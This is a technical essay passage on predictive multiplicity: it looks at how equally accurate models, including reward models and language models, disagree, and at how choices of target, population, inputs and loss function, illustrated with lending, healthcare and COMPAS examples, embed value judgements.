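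Near-best models may not differ much from one another, even when there are many of them. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* therefore measured three things separately: how many near-best models a pipeline produces, how often their predictions differ, and how far they rely on different features when they make the same prediction. The experiments used groups of 100 neural networks. The networks in a group differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, only in dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training), or in all three.

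On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the fewest near-best networks, but those networks disagreed the most and tended to overlap least in the features they relied on. Changing the data order or dropout produced more near-best networks, which were more alike. A lender who only counts its near-best models therefore learns little about how differently those models would treat applicants.

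In the study's image experiments, networks with similar accuracy could give different answers for many individual images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, average accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points within each group. Yet at least two near-best networks gave different answers for up to about half of the test photographs. On Fashion-MNIST, a simpler set of clothing images, the share was typically below 20%. These are ambiguity figures with margins of up to 3 points, so they do not estimate how often two tied networks disagree. The study did not run stress tests, but its measurements of features are relevant because networks that reach the same answer from different features may later disagree, once those features stop occurring together.

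### Reward models that agree until tuning begins

Alignment tuning often uses a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which people have marked the one they prefer. It assigns a score r to each answer y to a prompt x, and the probability that people prefer y₂ to y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

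In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5, a Google language model, from five seeds. They then trained each copy five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. At the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% for an assistant's replies. The standard deviations were below one point, so a developer choosing by accuracy could have picked any of the models.

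Eisenstein and colleagues next had each reward model choose the best of several summaries that a language model had written for the same post. Pairs of reward models chose the same summary this often:

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

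Scores are more informative than agreement here, because agreement falls as the number of options grows and two different summaries may be equally good. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models with a different pretraining seed gave the same picks an average score of 2.35. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement therefore also appeared in the other models' scores, and the rest depended on which reward model picked the summaries.

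Tuning makes the disagreement between reward models worse. Training a language model to earn higher scores leads it to produce answers unlike those in the preference data, which is in effect a change of population. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models' rankings of answers became less similar as tuning went on, especially when the penalty for departing from the reference model was weak.

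Combining reward models helps only with errors they do not share. In the summary task, a larger reward model scored the summary chosen using a single reward model above the reference model's ordinary output 85% of the time. This rose to 87% when the choice used the average score of five reward models with the same pretraining seed, and to 90% when their pretraining seeds differed. But when Eisenstein and colleagues tuned an assistant against such a combination, the share of its replies written as lists rose to roughly half, compared with about 8% in the preference data. The separate reward models also gave lists higher scores, so averaging could not correct the fault. As with the ink marks, retraining from another seed would not have exposed it.

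Newer measurements also show large differences between runs, but they are harder to interpret. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models identically from Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The variance of their scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. Raw scores can exaggerate disagreement because, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt leaves its preferences unchanged.

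*Why2Speak* (2026) compared models tuned with two training objectives, one rewarding accuracy and the other faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. It measured how much each model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The accuracy objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign of the effect depended on the seed. The faithfulness objective gave values from +0.063 to +0.110. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, but they show that a comparison based on one run of each could have favoured either objective.

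### Base models that differ only in their seed

Base models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can retrain small ones from scratch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). The runs differed in their starting weights and in the order and grouping of the training text. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across runs. The only outliers were two of the largest models, whose loss had jumped during training.

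The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, two models with a kappa of 0.5 would give the same answer about 63% of the time.

They also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but suspect that these reflect unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. D'Amour and colleagues' five copies of BERT differed by 3.35 points on a benchmark of social stereotypes, more than the gap between the top six models on its public leaderboard. If that benchmark is also unreliable, some of the spread may be noise.

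A stronger objection is that seeds may matter less as models grow, and several results support it:

- Fehlauer and colleagues found that models from different seeds became more alike early in training and then grew apart, although their loss kept falling. The larger models later became more alike again, whereas the smallest never did.
- Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether models could continue a repeated sequence. In some of the smaller models the seed decided whether they ever learned to do so. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded.
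- Zhao and colleagues partly reset a 0.5-billion-parameter model 80 times and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format and others did not. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same mixture, all of them did.

In these last two experiments, the task had a right answer, which small models sometimes failed to learn and larger ones learned reliably. In the question-forming task, however, the training questions supported two rules. Three-layer models mostly applied neither rule consistently, and their scores clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models followed the grammatical rule perfectly, but some followed the other rule. Making models larger may therefore remove differences caused by incomplete learning but not those caused by ambiguous data.

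All these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so it is uncertain how far this holds for the largest models. Zhao and colleagues describe training large models from many seeds as prohibitively expensive.

### Whether more tests remove the problem

A developer can reply that these results show only that the tests were too weak, and D'Amour and colleagues partly agree. Extra criteria for choosing among tied models resolve underspecification by definition and need not reduce accuracy. They studied, for example, a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Versions that differed only in their random seed relied to very different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests staff had ordered. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day predicted just as well on the ordinary test.

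Better tests can also bring scores closer to what matters in use. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder accuracy test for reward models. They score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on its widely used predecessor. Scores on the new test correlate highly with how well the reward models pick the best of several answers. This is good evidence that if several reward models tie on an easy test, a developer should try a harder test before calling the choice between them arbitrary.

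Tuning is harder to predict. *RewardBench 2* also reports that a good score is not enough for tuning, because the result also depends on the match between the reward model and the language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tuned several language models with the same set of publicly available reward models, and the reward model that gave the best result varied with the language model. A general test can show which reward models tend to work well, but the developer still has to test the combination it plans to use.

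Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass the next. In D'Amour and colleagues' language tests, models that did well on one test were often no better than average on another. If each new test independently rejects half of the tied models, about three of 100 remain after five tests, and the expected number falls below one after seven. The developer then has to train more models or decide which tests matter most.

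People can also test only for behaviours they have thought of. Eisenstein and colleagues found the excess of lists by examining the tuned models' output by hand, after the reward models had passed the usual test.

Choosing what to test does not always involve values. A clinic that is about to install a new camera has a factual reason to test its eye-disease models on that camera, since the models will be used with it. Whether a kidney model may rely on the timing of blood tests depends largely on whether the hospital expects its routines to stay the same. Comparing a skin model's accuracy across skin types is different, because a model can have excellent average accuracy and still be less accurate for one skin type. A developer who rejects a model for that reason has decided that patients with one skin type should not bear more of its errors.

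## Whether a single best model exists in principle

Someone who defends the most accurate model as neutral can accept that real models may be equally accurate and still make different predictions. Two cheap thermometers may show different readings in the same room, but the room has only one temperature. The defender argues that the lender's equally accurate models are likewise imperfect estimates of one best predictor. On this view, more data and larger models will bring them closer to it, and the choice between them will matter less as they converge. Most of the mathematics behind this argument is sound. How much it helps the defender depends on how close real models are to the best one, and on whether models that come to agree are also right.

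### Why the best predictor is unique

The defender's one best predictor is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which is defined only once someone has chosen a population, target, set of inputs and loss function. Suppose the lender has made these choices. Let p be the probability that a person with exactly the facts in an applicant's file will default. A prediction of default is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a prediction of repayment with probability p. Predicting default when p is above 0.5 and repayment when it is below therefore makes the fewest errors. Only one prediction is optimal for each applicant, unless p is exactly 0.5, in which case both are.

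Probability forecasts do not have even this exception. A common loss function for them is squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast f and the outcome y, where y is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Its expected value is

E[(f − y)²] = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is noise that no forecast can remove, and the second is zero only when f equals p. So even when an applicant's two possible outcomes are equally likely, there is still one best forecast, 0.5.

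### How closely near-optimal models must agree

No developer reaches the optimum, so the defender also needs to show that models close to it are close to each other. For yes-or-no predictions, the proof starts from the cost of a single departure. If p is 0.7, predicting default is wrong 30% of the time and predicting repayment 70% of the time, so the worse prediction adds 0.4 to the expected error. In general it adds |2p − 1|. A model's excess error e, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the optimum's, is the sum of these costs over the cases where it departs from the optimum:

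e = E[ |2p − 1| · 1{h(x) ≠ h*(x)} ],

where h is the model, h* is the optimal predictor, and the last factor is 1 where they differ and 0 elsewhere.

Now suppose that in every case the probabilities of the two outcomes differ by at least g, so that |2p − 1| ≥ g. Each departure from the optimum then adds at least g to a model's expected number of errors, so a model with excess error e can depart from the optimum on at most e/g of cases. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them departs from the optimum, so if both have excess error e, they disagree on at most 2e/g of cases. Black and colleagues prove this convergence result, which implies that disagreement vanishes as e goes to zero.

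The limit can still allow a lot of disagreement. If p is at least 0.55 or at most 0.45 for every applicant, g is 0.1. Two models that are each one percentage point less accurate than the best possible model (e = 0.01) can then disagree about as many as 20% of applicants, which happens if each gives the less likely answer for a different tenth of them. If p is always above 0.95 or below 0.05, g is 0.9, and two models with the same excess error can disagree about at most 2.2% of applicants.

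Most real populations include some people whose outcomes are almost coin flips. If a share s of cases falls inside the margin, models may disagree about all of them, and the limit on disagreement becomes s + 2e/g. Suppose that 3% of the lender's applicants have a p between 0.25 and 0.75, so g is 0.5 for the rest. With an excess error of 0.01, models can then disagree about up to 7% of applicants.

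The lender can't apply this formula with any confidence because it doesn't know e. Its model is 90% accurate, but the best possible model might be 91% or 97% accurate. If it is 97%, e is 0.07 and the formula limits disagreement to 31% of cases. That limit is useless because two models with 90% accuracy can never disagree on more than 20% of cases.

Picking the run with the highest test score does not reliably bring the lender closer to the optimum either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that random seeds that scored well on one test set did no better than average on a second. The networks' test scores varied substantially, but their accuracy on the underlying population hardly varied.

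### Whether more capable models disagree less

Black and colleagues divide error into three parts to explain why real models, which are still far from the optimum, can disagree more as they become more accurate. Noise is the error that even the optimal predictor makes. Bias is the difference between the optimal prediction and the majority prediction of all the models a pipeline might produce. Variance is how often a single model departs from that majority.

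Disagreement depends only on variance. If a share v of the models departs from the majority on a case, two models drawn at random disagree on it with probability 2v(1 − v), whether or not the majority is right. Switching to a more accurate type of model can therefore increase disagreement. Suppose that outcomes are fully predictable and that every model of a simple type misjudges the same 15% of applicants. These models are 85% accurate and never disagree. Models of a more complex type are right on average, but each misjudges a random 10% of applicants. They are 90% accurate, and two of them disagree on 18% of applicants.

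*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tested whether added complexity works like this in practice, using medical images. The study used two versions of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, one with 5.3 million parameters and one with 19.5 million. It trained 50 copies of each on five kinds of image.

| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of images on which all 50 copies agree |
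|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |

Where the larger network was clearly more accurate, its copies also agreed with each other more. In the other cases, neither accuracy nor agreement changed much. The result is compatible with Black and colleagues' theorem, which predicts more disagreement only if the extra accuracy comes with extra variance. But it counts against their expectation that accuracy and variance usually increase together as machine learning becomes more sophisticated.

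The evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests. The ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so a gain of 12.8 percentage points is 20 images. More importantly, the copies of each network started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of their last layer. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models disagreed considerably more when their pretraining seeds also differed. The medical study shows that larger networks can reduce one source of variance, but it didn't measure how much variance would remain if hospitals pretrained their own networks or collected their own images.

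The averages also hid changes for individual patients. When the larger network replaced the smaller one on the X-rays, average accuracy and agreement barely changed, but about 5% of images went from unanimous to disputed or the reverse.

### Disagreement as evidence that a model can improve

The defender has a better argument than the limit of 2e/g, because it does not require anyone to know the optimum. It starts from what happens when a developer averages two forecasts. Let D be the average squared difference between the forecasts of models f₁ and f₂, and let MSE be a model's average squared error. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use the identity

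D = 2 · [MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 · MSE(average of f₁ and f₂)].

If two models are equally accurate, the average of their forecasts has a lower squared error than either model, by a quarter of the mean squared difference between their forecasts. Suppose each model has a squared error of 0.10 and their forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points. The mean squared difference is then 0.04, so the average has an error of 0.09. Two equally accurate models that make different forecasts therefore cannot both be the best possible.

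Eaton and colleagues use this identity to show when separately trained models must agree. The average of two neural networks of a given size is a network of twice that size. So if doubling the size would hardly reduce the error, averaging can't reduce it much either, and the two networks' predictions must already be close. For networks that are nearly the best of their size, D is at most about four times the reduction in error from doubling. If doubling would lower the error from 0.100 to 0.099, D is at most 0.004, so their predictions typically differ by about six percentage points at most.

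This result holds even for inaccurate models, as long as they have stopped improving with size. It gives the defender a reason to expect well-trained large models to agree, but agreement may increase only slowly with size. Eaton and colleagues cite studies in which the error of large networks falls as a power of their size, with an exponent typically between 0.05 and 0.5. Halving the bound on D takes a network four times as large if the exponent is 0.5, and about a million times as large if it is 0.05.

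The theorem also assumes that training finds nearly the best network of each size, which developers can't guarantee. And a flat error curve may precede a sudden improvement. In one of Eaton and colleagues' examples about combining many models, almost all the available models are useless and one rare model is perfect. Until a developer draws the perfect model, the combinations agree closely and are badly wrong.

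### How to reconcile two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turn the same idea into a procedure that two parties can follow if they accept the same data. One party might be the lender and the other a rejected applicant with a model of her own. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose how large a difference between forecasts matters (ε) and what share of people may still have such a difference at the end (α). Collect the outcomes of people whose records neither model saw in training.
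2. Find everyone for whom the two forecasts differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of the population, stop.
3. Split these people into two groups, according to which model gives the higher forecast.
4. In each group, compare each model's average forecast with the actual rate of default. Select the group and model with the worst mismatch, measured as the group's share of the population times the square of the gap.
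5. Shift that model's forecasts for everyone in the group by the size of the gap, so that their average is right. Then return to step 2.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of borrowers, and 12% of the group defaults. Model A predicts an average default risk of 30% for the group, and model B predicts 10%. Model A's average is 18 percentage points too high, so the procedure lowers all of that model's forecasts for the group by that amount. This reduces model A's mean squared error over the whole population by 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003.

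While disagreement remains above α, at least one of the two groups contains α/2 of the population or more. The models' average forecasts for that group differ by more than ε, so at least one of those averages is wrong by at least ε/2. Each correction therefore lowers a model's squared error by at least αε²/8, or half that once Roth and colleagues allow for rounding. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end, and it ends only when the models' forecasts differ by more than ε for at most a fraction α of the population.

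Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. They attribute the many ties that other researchers have measured to searching within one model class, such as linear classifiers or shallow trees. Reconciling models can produce one outside their original class, as in the 100-person example, where the majority vote of the four tied classifiers was perfect but not linear.

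The amount of data needed grows as 1/(α³ε²), apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on how complex the models are or how many facts each file contains. For differences of 10 points (ε = 0.1) and a tolerance of 10% of people (α = 0.1), that expression is 100,000, five times the size of the lender's test set. Halving the tolerated share multiplies it by eight. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real pair of models may need less data.

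### What reconciliation leaves unresolved

Reconciliation guarantees that two models will agree, but not that their predictions will be correct. Roth and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day. The weather may be random, or it may be determined in advance, and no one can tell which from records of past weather. The procedure would correct this forecaster only if someone else offered better forecasts. It stops when the two available models agree, even if a third could improve on both.

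The guarantee is weaker for individuals than for groups. When model A's forecasts fall by 18 points for a tenth of all borrowers, A may have been right about some of them. The correction is an improvement on average, and the data can't show for whom it is a mistake. Roth and colleagues also discuss a man they call Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom the reconciled models still disagree. They concede that they can say nothing about his true probability and can guarantee only that few people are in his position. Because such cases are few, it is practical to have experts look at them or to use the forecast that favours the person.

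Reconciled forecasts can still fall on opposite sides of the lender's cut-off, because the procedure treats any difference smaller than ε as agreement. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that makes the models agree on both the forecast and the best decision for each person.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) adapts reconciliation to larger collections of models. The method repeatedly picks the two models that disagree most, finds which does worse on held-out records where they differ, and corrects it. On several data sets, this often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy remained competitive. However, the correction moves a model partly towards the actual outcomes and partly towards the collection's average forecast, so some of the agreement comes from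 the method's design rather than from evidence about who defaults.

Haghighat and colleagues add two techniques because reconciliation can't detect an error that all the models share. Local patching adjusts a model's forecast for a person if the model has been consistently too high or too low for similar people. Outlier correction finds people whose outcomes contradict the models' confident predictions and changes their records in the training data. If nearly all the models predicted that a borrower would repay and she defaulted, the data will now show that she repaid. This may remove clerical errors, but it can also delete the only evidence that the models are wrong about people like her.

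In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to relying on reconciliation for fairness. They argue that structural biases can lead all the equally good models to rate some qualified people as risky, in which case agreement between the models does not help those people.

### Whether large models are growing alike

If the defender of a single best model is right, the most capable models should already be converging. The boldest version of this idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input. The hypothesis is that, as models improve, their representations approach one shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from images and another from text.

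Later work supports only part of this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the usual similarity scores rise with network size even when nothing meaningful has converged. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores expected from randomly shuffled data. Similarity in the overall arrangement of the representations then largely disappeared, but two models still tended to place the same inputs next to each other, though not at the same distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures behind these two findings differ in more than scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the reported alignment may come from spurious correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

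Researchers can also compare models' answers, which is more direct. They look at the wrong answers, because more accurate models inevitably agree more often on the right ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models from the same company or with the same architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability rises.

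In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt compared 50 language models on prediction tasks. According to Eaton and colleagues, these models agreed much more often than they would if their errors were random.

How much of this agreement needs explaining depends on how often unrelated models would agree. Two independent models that are each 80% accurate should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. But if each model always gets the easy half of the questions right and gets the hard half right 60% of the time, they agree in this sense on 76% of questions, even though they are still 80% accurate and still independent on each question.

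Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards, allowing for question difficulty. The excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs on HELM it became slightly negative. This does not show that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models fail certain questions because of a shared weakness, the estimate treats those questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the similarity among them seemed to vanish, but it reappeared as other companies' models were added. On the Hugging Face data, difficulty could not explain some of the structure, which seemed to follow model families and developers.

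The leaderboard models are old, and the trend may have changed. Even if it has continued, shared errors are poor support for the idea that a single best model exists. The optimal predictor of correct answers would not choose the same wrong option as its rivals 60% of the time on questions it could have got right. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, but the link with model families suggests that models also become alike because they share sources.

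### The disagreement that remains

More data reduces variance, and more capacity can reduce bias. Together they should bring different models' forecasts closer to each other for the kinds of people who are common in the training population. The models will then also give the same yes-or-no decisions, except for people whose true probability is almost exactly at the cut-off.

People who are rare in the records present a different problem, which Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyse in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Suppose that one applicant in 80,000 belongs to a group that looks risky but always repays. If a lender trains on 80,000 loans, the probability that none of them went to someone in this group is about 37%. The records then contain no evidence for treating the group differently, and training a hundred models instead of one won't help, because they may all make the same mistake.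 Tripling the number of loans reduces the probability of missing the group to 5%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 times the original number. Cohen and colleagues prove that some failures of this kind cannot be made rare without additional independent data.

Models that converge on one population can still disagree on another. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the lender's past applicants is undefined for any kind of applicant not among them, so two models can both approach that predictor and still treat such an applicant differently. Eaton and colleagues cite research by Baek and colleagues in which agreement on new populations sometimes, but not always, rose in step with agreement on the old one. In an example from D'Amour and colleagues, epidemic forecasts agreed on the early cases but not on the peak.

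The defender is therefore right that a best predictor exists once someone has fixed the population, target, inputs and loss function. A developer who finds a large disagreement between tied models also has an epistemic reason to improve them before choosing one. But premise 1 of the argument from multiplicity concerns the models that developers can build. When the lender runs out of data or money, some of its models will still be tied, and the existence of a better one that nobody has found does not help it choose among them.

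## What a measure of accuracy takes for granted

The most accurate model is the one that best predicts a chosen outcome, for chosen people, from chosen facts, under a chosen way of scoring errors. A developer makes all four choices before comparing any models. Defenders of the most accurate model can still call it neutral if epistemic reasons alone can settle those choices.

### The target

Many US health systems run programmes that offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool scored patients from their insurance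 claims, without using race, and automatically marked those above the 97th percentile for the programme.

The manufacturer had trained the tool to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

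The two results are compatible because care for Black patients costs about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates how sick Black patients are. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

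The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same records, changing only the target. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the roughly 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
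| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is the best at predicting its own target, so each could be called the most accurate. But the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubles from the first model to the third.

The defender can answer that the manufacturer made a factual mistake. It wanted to find sick patients, but cost was a poor measure of sickness, and a better measure would have solved the problem without any appeal to fairness. This is partly right. The manufacturer confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a new target that combined health with cost reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

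But the facts do not settle what the programme is for. Total cost is a reasonable target for an insurer that wants to save money, and avoidable cost suits one that wants to prevent emergencies. Obermeyer and colleagues add that health has no single precise measure. Routine checks would not have raised the question of the programme's purpose. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional test of validity would have approved cost as a reliable and well-measured target.

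### The population and the inputs

Accuracy is an average over people, so it depends on which people the developer includes. Suppose model A is right about 95% of the lender's urban applicants and 75% of its rural ones, while model B is right about 92% and 90%. If a tenth of applicants are rural, A is more accurate, at 93.0% to B's 91.8%. If a fifth are rural, B is more accurate, at 91.6% to A's 91.0%. Changing the mix of applicants doesn't change any applicant's risk or the Bayes-optimal predictor, which gives the best prediction for each applicant separately. But a developer choosing between imperfect models has to decide how much each group's errors count.

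*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models predicting asthma attacks, psychiatric readmissions and deaths in intensive care performed worse in poorer populations.

The lender also knows only whether the people it lent to repaid. The model's test score therefore measures its accuracy on past borrowers, but the lender will use it on everyone who applies. The lender could learn about the others by lending to some people it would normally refuse, but that costs money, and the facts alone don't determine how much it should spend.

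An applicant's risk also depends on which facts the lender has. Suppose people with a certain income and level of debt default 20% of the time. Half of them have steady jobs and default 5% of the time, while the other half default 35% of the time. Without job histories, the best forecast is 20% for all of them, and with job histories it is 5% or 35%. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and each is Bayes-optimal for its own inputs.

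The extra fact lowers the expected squared error from 0.16 to about 0.14, which is an epistemic reason to include it. More information never makes the best possible predictor worse, so developers who leave a fact out usually have non-epistemic reasons, such as privacy, the cost of collecting it, or a law against using it.

### The cost of each kind of error

Even with the target, population and inputs fixed, different loss functions can have different best forecasts. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that carries over to lending. A borrower has a 40% chance of repaying nothing and a 60% chance of repaying between 80% and 100% of the loan, with every amount in that range equally likely. If the loss is squared error, the best forecast is the mean, which is 54% of the loan. If the loss is absolute error, the best forecast is the median, about 83%. A lender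 that knows only one of these forecasts cannot work out the other.

When the outcome is yes or no, the loss function has to weigh two kinds of error. A false alarm is a refusal to someone who would have repaid, and a missed case is a loan to someone who defaults. Let their costs be c_FP and c_FN, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If an applicant's probability of default is p, refusing costs (1 − p) · c_FP on average and lending costs p · c_FN. Refusing is cheaper when

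(1 − p) · c_FP < p · c_FN, or equivalently p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed case costs a lender five times as much as a false alarm, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. Plain accuracy counts the two errors equally, which puts the threshold at 1/2. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 25% risk. Lending to all of them produces about 25 missed cases and refusing them all produces about 75 false alarms, so lending is more accurate. But at five to one, the missed cases cost 125 units and the false alarms cost only 75. A lender that chooses the more accurate policy is in effect treating the two errors as equally costly.

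The lender can estimate its own losses from its accounts and might call the ratio a business fact, but those accounts leave out what a refused applicant loses, perhaps a car needed to get to work. If counting that loss triples the weight of a false alarm, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%, and the same 100 people get their loans. The repayment records do not show whether the lender ought to count the applicant's loss.

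### COMPAS and the distribution of errors

A cost ratio does not specify how errors should be distributed across different groups of people. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared more than 7,000 COMPAS scores with rearrests in the two years after scoring. Johnson recounts that the tool was almost twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future criminals as it was to wrongly label white defendants that way. It wrongly labelled white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants.

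Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. This is calibration across groups, which Obermeyer and colleagues write as

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

where Y is the outcome, R is the score, and W and B stand for the two groups.

Both sides can be right about the same tool. Suppose a tool gives everyone a score of either 60% or 20%, and the scores are exactly right in two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in how often their members reoffend.

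| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Scored 60% | 750, of whom 450 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Scored 20% | 250, of whom 50 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500, or 60% | 100 of 700, or 14% |
| False negative rate | 50 of 500, or 10% | 150 of 300, or 50% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who get the high score among those who do not reoffend. It is four times as high in group 1 as in the other group, even though each score means the same thing in both groups.

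A short formula shows that this is unavoidable. Let q be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of its high-scored people who reoffend, and m its false negative rate. The true positives are then q(1 − m) of the group, and there are (1 − v)/v false positives for each of them. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives

false positive rate = [q/(1 − q)] · [(1 − v)/v] · (1 − m).

If two groups have the same v and m but different q, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never gives a high score to someone who does not reoffend or never identifies a reoffender. Johnson credits formal proofs of this conflict to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg and colleagues. A developer can avoid the conflict with near-perfect prediction, but not with smaller gains in accuracy.

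Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Johnson argues that critics who give priority to false positives are in effect making a claim about how much harm each error does. She cites Castro's point that the US criminal justice system already harms Black people disproportionately. If the two errors do equal harm, the threshold is 1/2. If a false positive does twice as much harm to members of group 1, their threshold becomes 2/3, and a score of 60% no longer counts as high. People with the same risk would then get different labels, which supporters of calibration call unfair.

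The target matters here too, because ProPublica's analysis measured rearrest, and the police do not catch everyone who commits a crime. Johnson cites Johndrow and Lum, who warn that rearrest records are systemically biased against Black people. If so, some of the difference in q that produces the conflict comes from how the records measure reoffending.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science had argued about the cost of error long before machine learning. The best-known version is Richard Rudner's 1953 paper "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments". Its argument runs as follows:

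1. No evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one risks being wrong. This is inductive risk.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter.
5. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
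6. Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of their work.

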